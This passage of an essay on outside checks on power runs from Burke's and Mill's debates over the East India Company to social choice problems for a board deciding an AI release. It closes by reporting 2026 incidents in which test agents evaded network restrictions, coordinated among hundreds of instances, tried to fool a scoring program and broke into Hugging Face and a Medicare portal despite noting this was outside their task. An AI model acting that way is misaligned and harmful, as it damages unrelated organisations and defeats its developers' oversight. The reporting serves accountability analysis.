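Distance weakened this control further. Parliament declared in the same act that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, and it forbade the governor-general to start most wars without permission from London. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, still conquered a great deal of territory. Letters took months to arrive, so the Board often learned of a war only after it had begun.

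Burke had predicted that any such double government would break down, because either the directors would become clerks or the minister would leave everything to them. He was partly right, since the Board usually got its way on policy. But the directors could still recall a governor-general, and in 1844 they recalled Lord Ellenborough although the ministers wanted to keep him.

After 1784 Parliament renewed the Company's powers for about twenty years at a time. Each renewal was an important check because Parliament could change the terms without having to prove that the Company had done anything wrong. Ilbert says that the act of 1793 made no material change to how the Company governed. In 1813 Parliament let other British merchants trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading. In 1853 it took away the directors' right to hand out posts and opened the civil service to competition.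 Between renewals Parliament had to rely on the Board, whose members changed with governments at home. They held office at the king's pleasure, according to vLex's text of the *East India Company Act 1793*.

A large rebellion broke out in northern India in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred the Company's remaining powers to the Crown. A cabinet minister now governed India with the help of a council in London, which had no Indian member until 1907. The British government, which had been the outside check on the Company, was now in control itself, and only Parliament could check it. Parliament first made ministers in India answer to Indian voters in its act of 1919, but only for some of the provinces' work.

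### Burke's argument that power is a trust

The Company's defenders said that Fox's bill attacked "the chartered rights of men". Burke replies that there are two kinds of charter. Magna Carta restrains power, while the Company's charter creates power and a monopoly. He then concedes everything else. The Company had a legal right to its revenue of seven million pounds a year, its army of sixty thousand men and its rule over thirty million people, and it had paid honestly for that right. His argument runs:

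1. People are naturally equal, so any political power over others, and any privilege that shuts others out, is artificial.
2. Nobody can justify such a power as a private benefit for its holder. The holder ought to use it, in the end, for the good of the people under it.
3. A power that someone holds for the good of others is a trust.
4. Every trustee has to account for what he does, and the trust ends if he substantially departs from its purpose.
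5. The Company got its power from Parliament, so it has to account to Parliament.

Burke answers the objection that Parliament had sold the charter by saying that it had sold "our authority, not our controul". In his view, Parliament had a duty to supervise the power it granted and no right to sell that duty.

The first four steps are persuasive, and they would also apply to a company that never had a charter. The fifth explains why Parliament was responsible for the Company, but it doesn't show that making the Company accountable to Parliament would be enough. If the Company held its power for the benefit of Indians, one would expect it to be accountable to them. Burke says only that Parliament was the one body that could understand so large a subject and pass an effective remedy. He was probably right about the remedy in 1783.

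He also argues that Parliament may take power away only when the matter is important, the abuse is great and habitual, and the body holding the power cannot correct itself. Every government has some abuses, he says, so their existence alone does not justify taking its power away.

His best evidence concerns the last condition. In 1782 the House of Commons resolved that the directors should recall Hastings and William Hornby, the governor of Bombay. The proprietors told the directors to ignore the House. The directors investigated for four months anyway and decided on removal, but the proprietors met again and made them reverse the decision without looking at any of the papers. Burke's explanation is that stock was worth more for the influence it gave than for its dividends. The stock that qualified a man to be a director paid him about £160 a year, but within two months of landing in Bengal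 his son might sell a single contract for £40,000. Men who had made fortunes in India, or hoped to, therefore bought stock for the votes and used them to protect the officials who could enrich them. The Company's officials were in effect choosing the directors who were supposed to control them. This is *capture*, and it had happened inside the Company before any outside check existed.

Burke was arguing for his own party's bill, and some of his claims, such as the claim that the Company had broken every treaty it made, are too sweeping to take literally. His account of the recall is easier to trust because he gave it to the House whose resolution the proprietors had defied.

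### Domination by a kind ruler

Burke accepts that merchants may sometimes be fit to rule. He says he has known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen and statesmen with the minds of pedlars, and he refuses to destroy an established government because of a theory. On his principles, a company that ruled well would still have had to account to Parliament, but Parliament could not have taken its power away.

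The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the power itself. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because his master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. For Pettit, this makes the slave unfree, however kind his master is. To be free, he needs some protection that does not rely on the master's goodwill. Unlike James Mill's argument, Pettit's does not depend on a prediction that rulers will abuse their power.

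A story in Burke's speech shows that dependence can change how people behave. Faizullah Khan ruled a territory smaller than Norfolk, and even one of his accusers supposed that he had at least doubled its population and revenue. When Company officials demanded cavalry and money from him, he played down how well his people farmed the land, denied that there were many of them, and tried to prove that he had sent back peasants who fled to him. A prince under a kinder ruler than the Company would also have had some reason to hide his success if that ruler could still take whatever it liked.

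Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere has nearly as many options as a free man. They also doubt that anyone could be completely free of domination, since a large enough group of neighbours could always combine against one person. The point about neighbours seems right, and it means that a check can reduce domination but never abolish it. The argument about likelihood is weaker when interference is unlikely only because the slave takes care to please his master, since he is then already giving something up.

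Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to employers in *Private Government* (2017). She defines a government as any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is *private* if the people under it have no say in its decisions and no standing to demand reasons for them. She argues that many American workplaces fit this description, since employers can often dismiss people for what they say or do outside work. She wants workers to have a voice in running the firm, as they do through their seats on the boards of large German companies.

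The main objection is that this argument would justify public checks on almost any private power. A householder can turn away a guest, and a café owner can sack a waiter. If all such power needed a public check, boards would have to supervise every home and shop, and the boards would have a good deal of power themselves. The Company's defenders raised a similar objection in 1783, when they asked whether the charters of the Bank of England and the City of London would be safe if Parliament could break this one. Burke said that those charters would have no security if their holders behaved as the Company had. That answers the question about charters, but people who own a house or a shop may still want to know where the principle stops.

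Employers have little power over people who can easily leave. A waiter doesn't depend much on the owner's goodwill if another café across the road needs staff. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a version of this point against Anderson in a reply printed in her book, arguing that firms have to compete for workers. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. That comparison doesn't fit a town with plenty of vacancies, but it is reasonable for someone who would lose her health insurance by leaving, or whose skills only one local firm can use. Whether the right to leave answers Anderson's argument therefore depends on what a worker would lose by going.

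The people under the Company would have lost a great deal by leaving, and sometimes they could not leave at all. Burke says that crowds fled Awadh, a state under the Company's control, and that troops lined its frontier to keep the inhabitants in. The Company made Faizullah Khan promise not to shelter farmers who escaped from Awadh. It also agreed with the Marathas, a rival power, that neither would shelter people fleeing the other. A controller cannot defend itself by saying that people are free to leave if it stops them from leaving, as the Company did.

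### Whether British control protected Indians

Indians had no vote for the Parliament that was supposed to protect them, and Burke saw that this made reform harder. Company men came home rich, married into good families and sat in the Commons, so a member who voted for reform offended people who could return a favour or retaliate, while the Indians he helped could not even thank him.

Burke adds that earlier conquerors of India had settled there. If they ruined the country, they and their children had to live with the damage, and they soon became less savage. English officials arrived as boys and hoped to leave with a fortune while still young. Their short stay gave them a reason to make money quickly, and they would not have to live in India afterwards.

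Historians generally accept that private plunder declined after the mid-1780s. P. J. Marshall's *East Indian Fortunes* (1976) describes the huge sums that Company servants made in Bengal in the decades after Plassey. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised official salaries and forbade revenue collectors to trade. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the Board of Control, because Cornwallis was also an honest man. Parliament had given him the power to overrule his own council, so he faced fewer restraints than Hastings had.

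Punishment had less effect. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. Nicholas Dirks argues in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006) that the affair made the empire more respectable, because it let the British blame its crimes on a few individuals and carry on ruling.

Other harms continued or grew. Cornwallis shut Indians out of the senior posts, and the wars of conquest went on under the Board. The Company kept its monopoly of Bengal opium, which helped to pay for Britain's tea from China, even after Parliament ended its other trade. Corrupt officials had cost the Company money and embarrassed Parliament, whereas conquest and opium brought Britain land and revenue. This is roughly what James Mill's theory would predict, though nobody knows how the Company would have behaved without any check.

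### John Stuart Mill's defence of the Company

John Stuart Mill worked for the Company for thirty-five years, starting at seventeen, and drafted its petition against abolition, so he knew how it worked but was hardly neutral. In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter of his book on representative government, he argues that Parliament made a serious mistake in 1858.

He begins by arguing that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, but that responsibility to anyone else is as likely to do harm as good. This counts against every arrangement in this history. Government of India under the British people's control is still despotism, he argues, and there is no reason to expect twenty million despots who are ignorant of India to do better than a few who know it.

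Mill expected the British public to interfere rarely, and usually in the wrong place. Many people in England thought it fair for government schools in India to offer Bible lessons to anyone who asked for them, but Hindu parents would have seen this as an attempt to convert their children. English settlers were a worse problem. Mill thought no group in India needed restraining more, yet they had friends and newspapers, and they shared a language with the voters at home. If they opposed a measure that protected Indians, ministers generally found it easier to give way.

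He does think publicity helps. Officials who have to defend themselves in public know that one or two of their judges may understand the subject, and the opinion of those few can matter more than that of thousands who don't. This is a good argument for giving an outside check the power to publish, even if most people never read what it publishes.

Mill's solution is a permanent body of experts who govern, with ministers keeping only the right to inspect and to veto. He gives several reasons for thinking that the Company had become such a body:

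- It had no other country to look after, whereas a cabinet minister thinks about English politics and soon moves on.
- Its members had mostly spent their careers on India, and their reputations depended on governing it well.
- It could gain very little by governing badly.
- It could argue India's case when Parliament gave in to some English interest.
- The Crown in effect chose the governor-general, who usually had no friends or relations among the officials he promoted.

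The account of promotion is convincing because it describes a precaution that worked without requiring anyone to be especially virtuous. The Company also had less to gain from misrule by then, since Parliament had fixed its dividend in 1833 and shareholders got no more if taxes went up. But the dividend was paid out of Indian revenue however badly Indians fared, so shareholders had no reason to want good government either.

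The larger difficulty is that Mill assumes Indians were not fit to govern themselves. He calls India "semi-barbarous" but offers no test for when it had stopped being so, which would have left the experts governing it to judge whether they were still needed. Burke, who like Mill had never been to India, thought its people had been civilised while the British were still living in the woods. On Pettit's view, even a body as able and honest as the one Mill describes would have dominated the people it ruled, because they could not question or remove it.

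Mill also noticed that when the British public took up an Indian cause, it tended to hear from deposed princes and from landholders who resented the state's attempts to protect their tenants. The tenants had no way of reaching the public. In 1793 Cornwallis had permanently fixed what the landholders of Bengal owed the state, but he left the cultivators with little protection against higher rents. Votes for Indians would not have settled this conflict, because an elected Indian government would also have had to choose between landholders and cultivators.

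## Three groups decide on one AI release: when interests cannot be added up

A representative check on an AI company would also have to choose between groups whose interests conflict. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. A public board can block the release, and it has three options:

- R: release the model now
- A: release it after an outside audit
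- H: hold it back

Three groups of equal size have one vote each on the board. The software firms want R because the model would help them repair their products. They would accept an audit but not a hold. The banks also want the model, but thieves could use it too, so the banks want an audit first and would rather have no release than an unaudited one. The water companies prefer H because they run old equipment that they can't repair quickly. They put A last because they think an audit would miss the worst dangers and give everyone false assurance, while an unaudited release would at least keep people on guard.

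| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software firms | R | A | H |
| 2. Banks | A | H | R |
| 3. Water companies | H | R | A |

### A majority against every option

Suppose the board compares the options two at a time. The software firms and the water companies prefer R to A, so R beats A by two votes to one. The software firms and the banks prefer A to H, so A beats H. The banks and the water companies prefer H to R, so H beats R. Each group has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a *majority cycle*, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever option the board chooses, two of the three groups will prefer the same alternative to it.

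A board that wants to finish its meeting will probably vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. The result depends on where it starts:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against A | R | R against H | H |
| A against H | A | A against R | R |
| H against R | H | H against A | A |

The option left out of the first vote always wins. So a chair who wants R can suggest that the board first decide between an audit and a hold, which sounds sensible. This is *agenda power*, the ability to change a result by choosing what people vote on and in what order. The chair doesn't have to persuade anyone, or even vote. If the company's staff draw up the agenda, they may be able to steer the board without changing its formal powers.

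Voters can counter this if they anticipate the later vote. When R faces A first, the software firms can work out that R will win and then lose to H, which they like least. They do better to vote for A in the first round, even though they prefer R, because A will then beat H.

Now suppose the water companies see evidence that audits work and change their ranking to H, then A, then R. The banks and the water companies prefer A to R, and the software firms and the banks prefer A to H. A beats both of the others, so the order of votes no longer matters as long as everyone votes honestly.

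The cycle has gone because the groups now see the options as points on one line, from least to most cautious, in the order R, A, H. Each group has a favourite point and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, because a graph of them along the line has one peak. The water companies' old ranking had a peak at each end and its lowest point at A. With three options, preferences are single-peaked if at least one option is nobody's worst. In the original table, every option is somebody's worst.

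The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always produces a proper ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the middle voter's favourite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Here the middle voter is the banks. The groups can disagree about which option is best as long as they agree on what the disagreement is about.

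Some political theorists hope that discussion will produce this kind of agreement, and there is some evidence that it can. In one experiment, discussion made participants' preferences more nearly single-peaked. But Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that those preferences already had a majority winner before the discussion, so there was no cycle to resolve. In the example, information about audits ended the cycle. A board that finds itself in a cycle could look for a factual dispute behind it before voting again.

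Even this may not help when the options differ in several ways at once. A real board might have to settle how long to delay a model, who gets to use it, and who pays if it does damage. Ingham describes theorems about such choices. If people generally like compromises between options, and the options vary along a single line, some option beats all the others. But with two or more dimensions there is almost never such an option, because two groups can nearly always find a trade in which each gives way on what matters less to it, and which leaves the third group worse off.

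Dividing money is the clearest case. Suppose the company offers the three groups $90 million, and the board starts with $30 million each. The software firms and the banks can outvote this division with a plan that gives them $45 million each and the water companies nothing. The water companies can then offer the software firms $50 million and keep $40 million. That leaves the banks with nothing, so they can offer the water companies an equal split, $45 million each. For any division, two of the groups can vote for another that gives them both more.

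### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the board just needs a better voting rule. The American economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one. He published his result in 1951. In its modern form, it has five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule has to work for any coherent rankings people might have, including the water companies' original one.
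2. Social ordering: the rule has to rank the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, but never in a circle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers A to H, the collective ranking puts A above H.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everybody else wants.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of R against A depends only on how each person ranks R against A, and not on where they put H.

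Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five.

A standard proof also uses the board's cycle. A set of people is *decisive* if the collective ranking always follows them when they agree. Everybody together is decisive, by the weak Pareto condition. Now suppose the software firms and the banks are decisive together. In the original table, both prefer A to H, so the collective ranking puts A above H. If it also puts R above H, the software firms have got their way on that pair against both other groups. If it doesn't, then R comes below A, and the banks have got their way on R and A against both other groups. By independence, the group that prevailed would do so wherever people placed the third option, and a further step extends its power to every pair. A decisive set with more than one member therefore contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating the argument eventually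 leaves one person, who is a dictator.

Majority voting on pairs breaks the second condition. The *Borda count* avoids cycles by giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, but it breaks the fifth condition. In the original table every option gets six points. If the water companies now move R above H, R gets seven points and beats A, although nobody has changed their mind about R and A. The count also rewards voters who misreport their rankings. Jean-Charles de Borda, who reintroduced the method in the eighteenth century, is said to have answered this criticism by saying that his scheme was for honest people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in an idealised case, a standard method for training AI on people's choices between answers ranks the answers by Borda count.

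Arrow's theorem concerns what a voting rule can guarantee for every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't imply that most votes produce cycles. The board can still decide by using a rule that its members accepted in advance.

The theorem also allows some voting rules to be better than others. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) applied five rules to the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. They measured how much the final ranking changed when they removed one candidate, and how well it respected majority preferences. The Borda count most often did best on both measures. In one ward in Renfrewshire, all five rules put the same candidate first and disagreed only about the others. The researchers did not count cycles, and they warn that a ranking can be stable and have majority support without being fair, because a large minority may deserve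 some representation too.

Loosening the second condition, so that the collective ranking must be consistent in its definite preferences but not in its ties, achieves less than one might hope. Allan Gibbard showed that any rule meeting this looser condition and the others gives each member of some group a veto. The group gets its way when all its members agree, and any one member can stop the collective ranking from going against him. This resembles Madison's plan for rival interests to restrain one another, and it has the same drawback, since people without a veto have no protection.

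### Counting how much people care

Arrow's rules use only rankings. They ignore how strongly people feel, and the board might do better if it knew. Suppose each group scores the options from 0 to 100:

| | R | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software firms | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 2. Banks | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 3. Water companies | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 160 | 150 |
| Total if group 3 counts double | 200 | 160 | 250 |

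The rankings are the same as in the original table, but now there is a winner, A, with the highest total of 160. But if the water companies count double, H wins easily with 250.

Much smaller changes than doubling one group's weight can make any of the three options win. H overtakes A if the water companies count for more than 1.1 times as much as each of the other groups. If instead the software firms count for more than 1.25 times as much, R wins.

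A group might deserve more weight because it has more members, which the board can count, or because its members have more at stake, which is much harder to measure. Rating everyone's outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that the software firms' worst outcome, going without a useful tool, is as bad for them as the water companies' worst outcome is for the water companies.

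Scores can have an exact meaning if people compare gambles. The software firms' 60 for A can mean that they see no difference between getting A for certain and taking a 60 per cent chance of R with a 40 per cent chance of H. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used scores of this kind to prove a theorem that seems to favour adding them up. He assumes that:

- each group makes consistent choices between gambles, so that its score for a gamble is the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances;
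- the board's own choices between gambles are consistent in the same way;
- if every group is indifferent between two gambles, the board is too.

The board must therefore rank the options by a weighted sum of the groups' scores, *W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *w*₃*U*₃, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Each group's score for a coin toss between two outcomes has to be halfway between its scores for those outcomes, and so does the board's. A weighted sum is the only formula based on the groups' scores that always averages this way.

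This doesn't contradict Arrow, because Harsanyi uses information about gambles that Arrow's rules leave out. But Harsanyi's three assumptions don't determine what weights the board should use. The water companies could describe the same choices on a scale from 0 to 200, and the board would then have to halve their weight to get the same answer. Amartya Sen proved that scores don't help escape Arrow's result unless there is some way to compare them between people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

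Harsanyi's theorem has other critics. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption about the board. If two groups have equally good claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first group, but the two options have the same weighted sum. Others doubt that the scores measure welfare at all. A group that dislikes risk will give a safe compromise a high score even if the group gains little from it. Both objections seem reasonable, and they count against treating the total as a measure of how well off everybody is.

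Arrow doubted that people's welfare could be compared at all. He saw no sense in adding a magnitude in one person's mind to a magnitude in another's. Harsanyi thought that we can compare welfare by imagining ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. People make such comparisons all the time, for example when they give up a train seat to somebody on crutches. It is less clear that anyone can do this accurately enough to tell a weight of 1.0 from a weight of 1.2.

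Refusing to compare people's interests at all has odd results too. If we take some money from a rich man and give it to a poor one, the poor man is in favour and the rich man is against. If the money goes the other way, one person is again in favour and one against. Somebody who looks only at the pattern of preferences has no reason to treat the two transfers differently.

Sen suggested a position between these extremes. He argued that we can say the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned, even without an exact scale for either. Rough comparisons are sometimes enough for the board too. If the software firms and the banks count equally, and the water companies count for no more than either, the result is A whatever the water companies' exact weight. But if the water companies might count for anything from half as much to twice as much as the others, the scores don't settle the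 question.

The board could also ask for grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", and choose the option with the highest median grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left such methods out. But everyone has to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If they might not, a result much like Arrow's applies.

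### Three assessors who contradict themselves

An expert check may not avoid these problems, even though its members give opinions about facts. Suppose the board hands the decision to three assessors and tells them to block the model if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate, and otherwise to let it through.

| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards inadequate? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
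| Assessor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Assessor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Assessor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each assessor has applied the rule correctly, but together they find that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that nobody should block it.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether he is liable. In another of their examples, workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Separate majorities think that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, and that they can afford it. But each worker rejects one of these three points, so they all vote against the guard.

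List and Pettit then prove that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. No procedure that accepts any coherent set of opinions, gives every member the same influence, and treats every question in the same way can guarantee answers that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), their theorem was the first of many on combining judgments. It resembles Arrow's theorem, but neither follows trivially from the other.

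The assessors therefore have to give something up. They could let a senior member decide when the votes conflict, leave one of the questions open, or discuss the evidence until their opinions are closer together. They could also vote only on the two factual questions and apply the rule to the results, which would block the model, or vote only on whether to block it, which would release it. So whoever chooses the procedure decides the case, much as the chair did by choosing the order of votes.

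Unlike preferences, the assessors' findings can be true or false, so one can ask which procedure makes fewer mistakes. Suppose each assessor independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each factual question. If the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, voting on the facts blocks it about 61 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 49 per cent. If the model is dangerous but its safeguards are good enough, voting on the facts wrongly blocks it about 17 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 11 per cent. Voting on the facts is therefore better at blocking unsafe releases but also blocks more safe ones, so choosing a procedure requires deciding which mistake is worse. These figures overstate the accuracy of both procedures, because assessors who all rely on the company's own tests are likely to make the same mistakes.

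Voting on the facts also gives assessors a reason to be dishonest. Assessor 2 thinks the safeguards are adequate and the model should be released. If she reports honestly that the model has a dangerous capability, her colleagues' votes on the safeguards will block the release. She can prevent this by saying the capability isn't dangerous. A board that wanted reliable findings might prefer to publish each assessor's full reasoning along with the totals.

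### Riker and Mackie on the will of the people

The American political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from results like Arrow's. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacks the idea that policy should be whatever the people want. He argues that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and that there is no way to tell which winner is right without using some voting rule. People may also have voted strategically, or somebody may have rigged the agenda. He concludes that a vote can't reveal a popular will. Riker asks only that democracy let voters remove a bad ruler, and he describes it as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

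The board example illustrates his worry about manipulation. Suppose the water companies actually trust audits, so that their real ranking is H, then A, then R. If R faces A first and everybody votes honestly, A wins. But the water companies can pretend to distrust audits and vote for R in the first round. R then beats A and loses to H, their first choice. Honest water companies would have cast the same votes under the original table, so an observer can't tell from the record whether a majority really prefers R to A.

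It doesn't follow that every vote is uninterpretable. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, compares this reasoning to that of a man who isn't sure what his wife just said and concludes that he can never be sure what she has said. The blog post *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* similarly accuses Riker of treating what is possible as real, and adds that later research has found political opinion to be roughly one-dimensional. If so, cycles should be rare when people vote on broad political programmes.

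The political theorist Gerry Mackie wrote a book against Riker, arguing that cycles are rare in real politics and that attempts to rig an agenda hardly ever succeed. Riker and his followers had collected about a dozen historical examples of successful manipulation. Mackie argued that each one either did not happen or has very weak evidence behind it. Dowding considers this the best part of the book. Mackie also points out that a manipulator has to know roughly what people want, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can know this.

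He also questions Arrow's independence condition. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would rule out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether they collectively preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush. Nader was on the ballot, so opinions of him were relevant in the ordinary sense. This is a fair reason not to treat the condition as obvious, but dropping it leads to methods such as the Borda count, which have their own problems.

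Ingham thinks Mackie overstates his case. Mackie relies partly on laboratory experiments in which groups reached stable decisions, but the experimenters had deliberately given those groups preferences with no majority winner. The experiments show that groups whose preferences form a cycle eventually stop voting. If the board settles on H, the software firms and the banks both still prefer A. Studies of real electorates have found no conclusive evidence of cycles, but they looked at choices between a few candidates, not at budgets or tax rates.

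Mackie is probably right about most elections, and Ingham about choices with many adjustable parts. A board setting the terms of an AI release faces a choice more like writing a tax law than electing a president. It should expect that some majority would prefer a different package of terms, so it would be unwise to describe its decision as what the public wants.

Riker fell back on the claim that voters can at least remove officials. Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that this fails too. The difficulty is that removal has to be connected to how officials behave. Ingham imagines an election in which the incumbent loses only if a majority votes against him and a hundred dice then all come up six. Voters can remove him, in a sense, but he has no reason to care what they think. More realistically, all the candidates might come from one class and share the same views,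 so replacing any of them would change nothing. A board whose qualified members all come from the AI industry could have the same problem.

Dowding defends a modest version of Riker's view. He argues that voters don't need a common will as long as bad officials are more likely to lose their posts than good ones. This seems right, and it suits an outside check, because people can often recognise a disaster without agreeing on a policy. But a board member who always sacrifices the water companies' interests to those of the other two groups could keep his seat indefinitely. Macaulay's objection that a majority can profit by plundering the rest applies to removing officials as well as to making laws.

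### Agreeing only on a minimum

One reply is that a check against disaster doesn't need to rank every option. If the board had a fourth option, to release the model together with working instructions for shutting off a city's water, all three groups would put it last. Any rule that follows unanimous preferences would rank it below R, A and H, even if it ranked those three in a circle. The board could therefore block it without comparing anybody's welfare, whatever order it voted in.

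This is a good reply for some cases, including much of what safety regulators do. People at Edenville disagreed about the height of the lake, but nobody wanted the dam to break.

A minimum can also protect a few people whose needs a vote would override. Dowding adapts Mackie's example of a university reception that can serve only one drink. Five business school guests want beer, and four theologians don't drink alcohol. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four. A Borda count over six drinks gives coffee 40 points and beer 25, but if the organiser adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list, beer wins by 61 to 56. Neither method reliably protects the theologians, so Dowding would give them a right to something they can drink. Judges still have to decide which needs deserve such a right, and they may disagree.

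The harder problem is that a proposed release carries only some chance of disaster. Suppose the software firms would accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that attackers use the model to cut off a city's water, the banks one in 10,000, and the water companies one in 100,000. All three would agree to block a release only if its risk exceeded one in 1,000, which is the software firms' limit. A check that acts only when everybody agrees therefore enforces the limit of whoever tolerates the most risk. If the developer is one of the parties that must agree, the check can never be stricter than the developer's own limit.

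The board could vote on the limit instead. The possible limits lie on a line, so if preferences are single-peaked, the banks' limit of one in 10,000 would beat every alternative. Disagreement about the amount of risk is therefore manageable, but the board would no longer be relying on a minimum that everybody accepts. It would be adding up preferences again, in one of the cases where this works well.

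The board also has to decide who may bear the risk. Suppose one release would expose ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each, and another would expose the thousand people of a small town to a one-in-a-hundred chance. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, so a limit on total expected deaths treats the two releases alike. A limit of one in 100,000 on the risk to any one person allows the first release and blocks the second. If everybody voted for whichever release was safer for themselves, the town would be outvoted. The board can't choose between these limits just by agreeing that there should be no disasters.

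The purpose of the risk matters too. Most people would accept more danger from a model that helps to cure a disease than from one that writes better advertisements. Once the board has to consider how large a risk is, who bears it and what they get in return, its decision has several dimensions again, and cycles can return. Replacing the board with one expert doesn't fully solve this. Suppose she compares three release plans two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three considerations. If the plans rank X, Y, Z on the size of the risk, Y, Z, X on who bears it and Z, X, Y on the benefit, her own preferences will form a cycle. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a person weighing moral considerations, because a consideration's ranking of the options can't change as a voter's can. Even if Hurley is right, the expert has to decide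 how much each consideration counts, and the people affected may reasonably disagree with that decision.

Agreement on a minimum is most useful when holding a model back is fairly safe. If attackers will soon have another company's model that can find the same holes, using this one to find them first might make the water companies safer. Even though all three groups want to keep the water running, they could disagree about whether R or H is more likely to do it.

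## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the argument from harm to outsiders

In 2026, AI models from at least four developers broke into the computers of unrelated organisations. This happened during training or testing, while the models were running as *agents*, which means they could use a computer over many steps without a person approving each one. None of the developers wanted its models to attack a real organisation. These cases therefore support an argument for outside checks that doesn't depend on anyone misusing power on purpose. A developer that takes a risk gets much of the benefit, while outsiders bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

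### The break-ins

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security holes. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but the agents got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between the 10th and the 13th. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

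OpenAI let researchers from two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool OpenAI's scoring program. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because the program did not make the check they were trying to get past.

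OpenAI had some warning before the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how far this had gone, and OpenAI restarted the tests shortly before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own models were responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

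The Australian government waited much longer to be told of a breach. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. The statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. OpenAI sent the message to an address for tip-offs from the public, where agency staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week later.

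OpenAI said in that email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but in its apology of 28 September it said that the agent had retrieved some. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the apology at length. OpenAI has still found no sign that the agent saw anyone's medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also said that the agents' contact with three other government sites looked entirely normal. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that on one of those sites its agents had used an exposed access key to query a state health agency's reporting system. Ministers had been reassuring the public with information that came largely from OpenAI, and the government's own systems had not detected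 the Medicare breach.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details:

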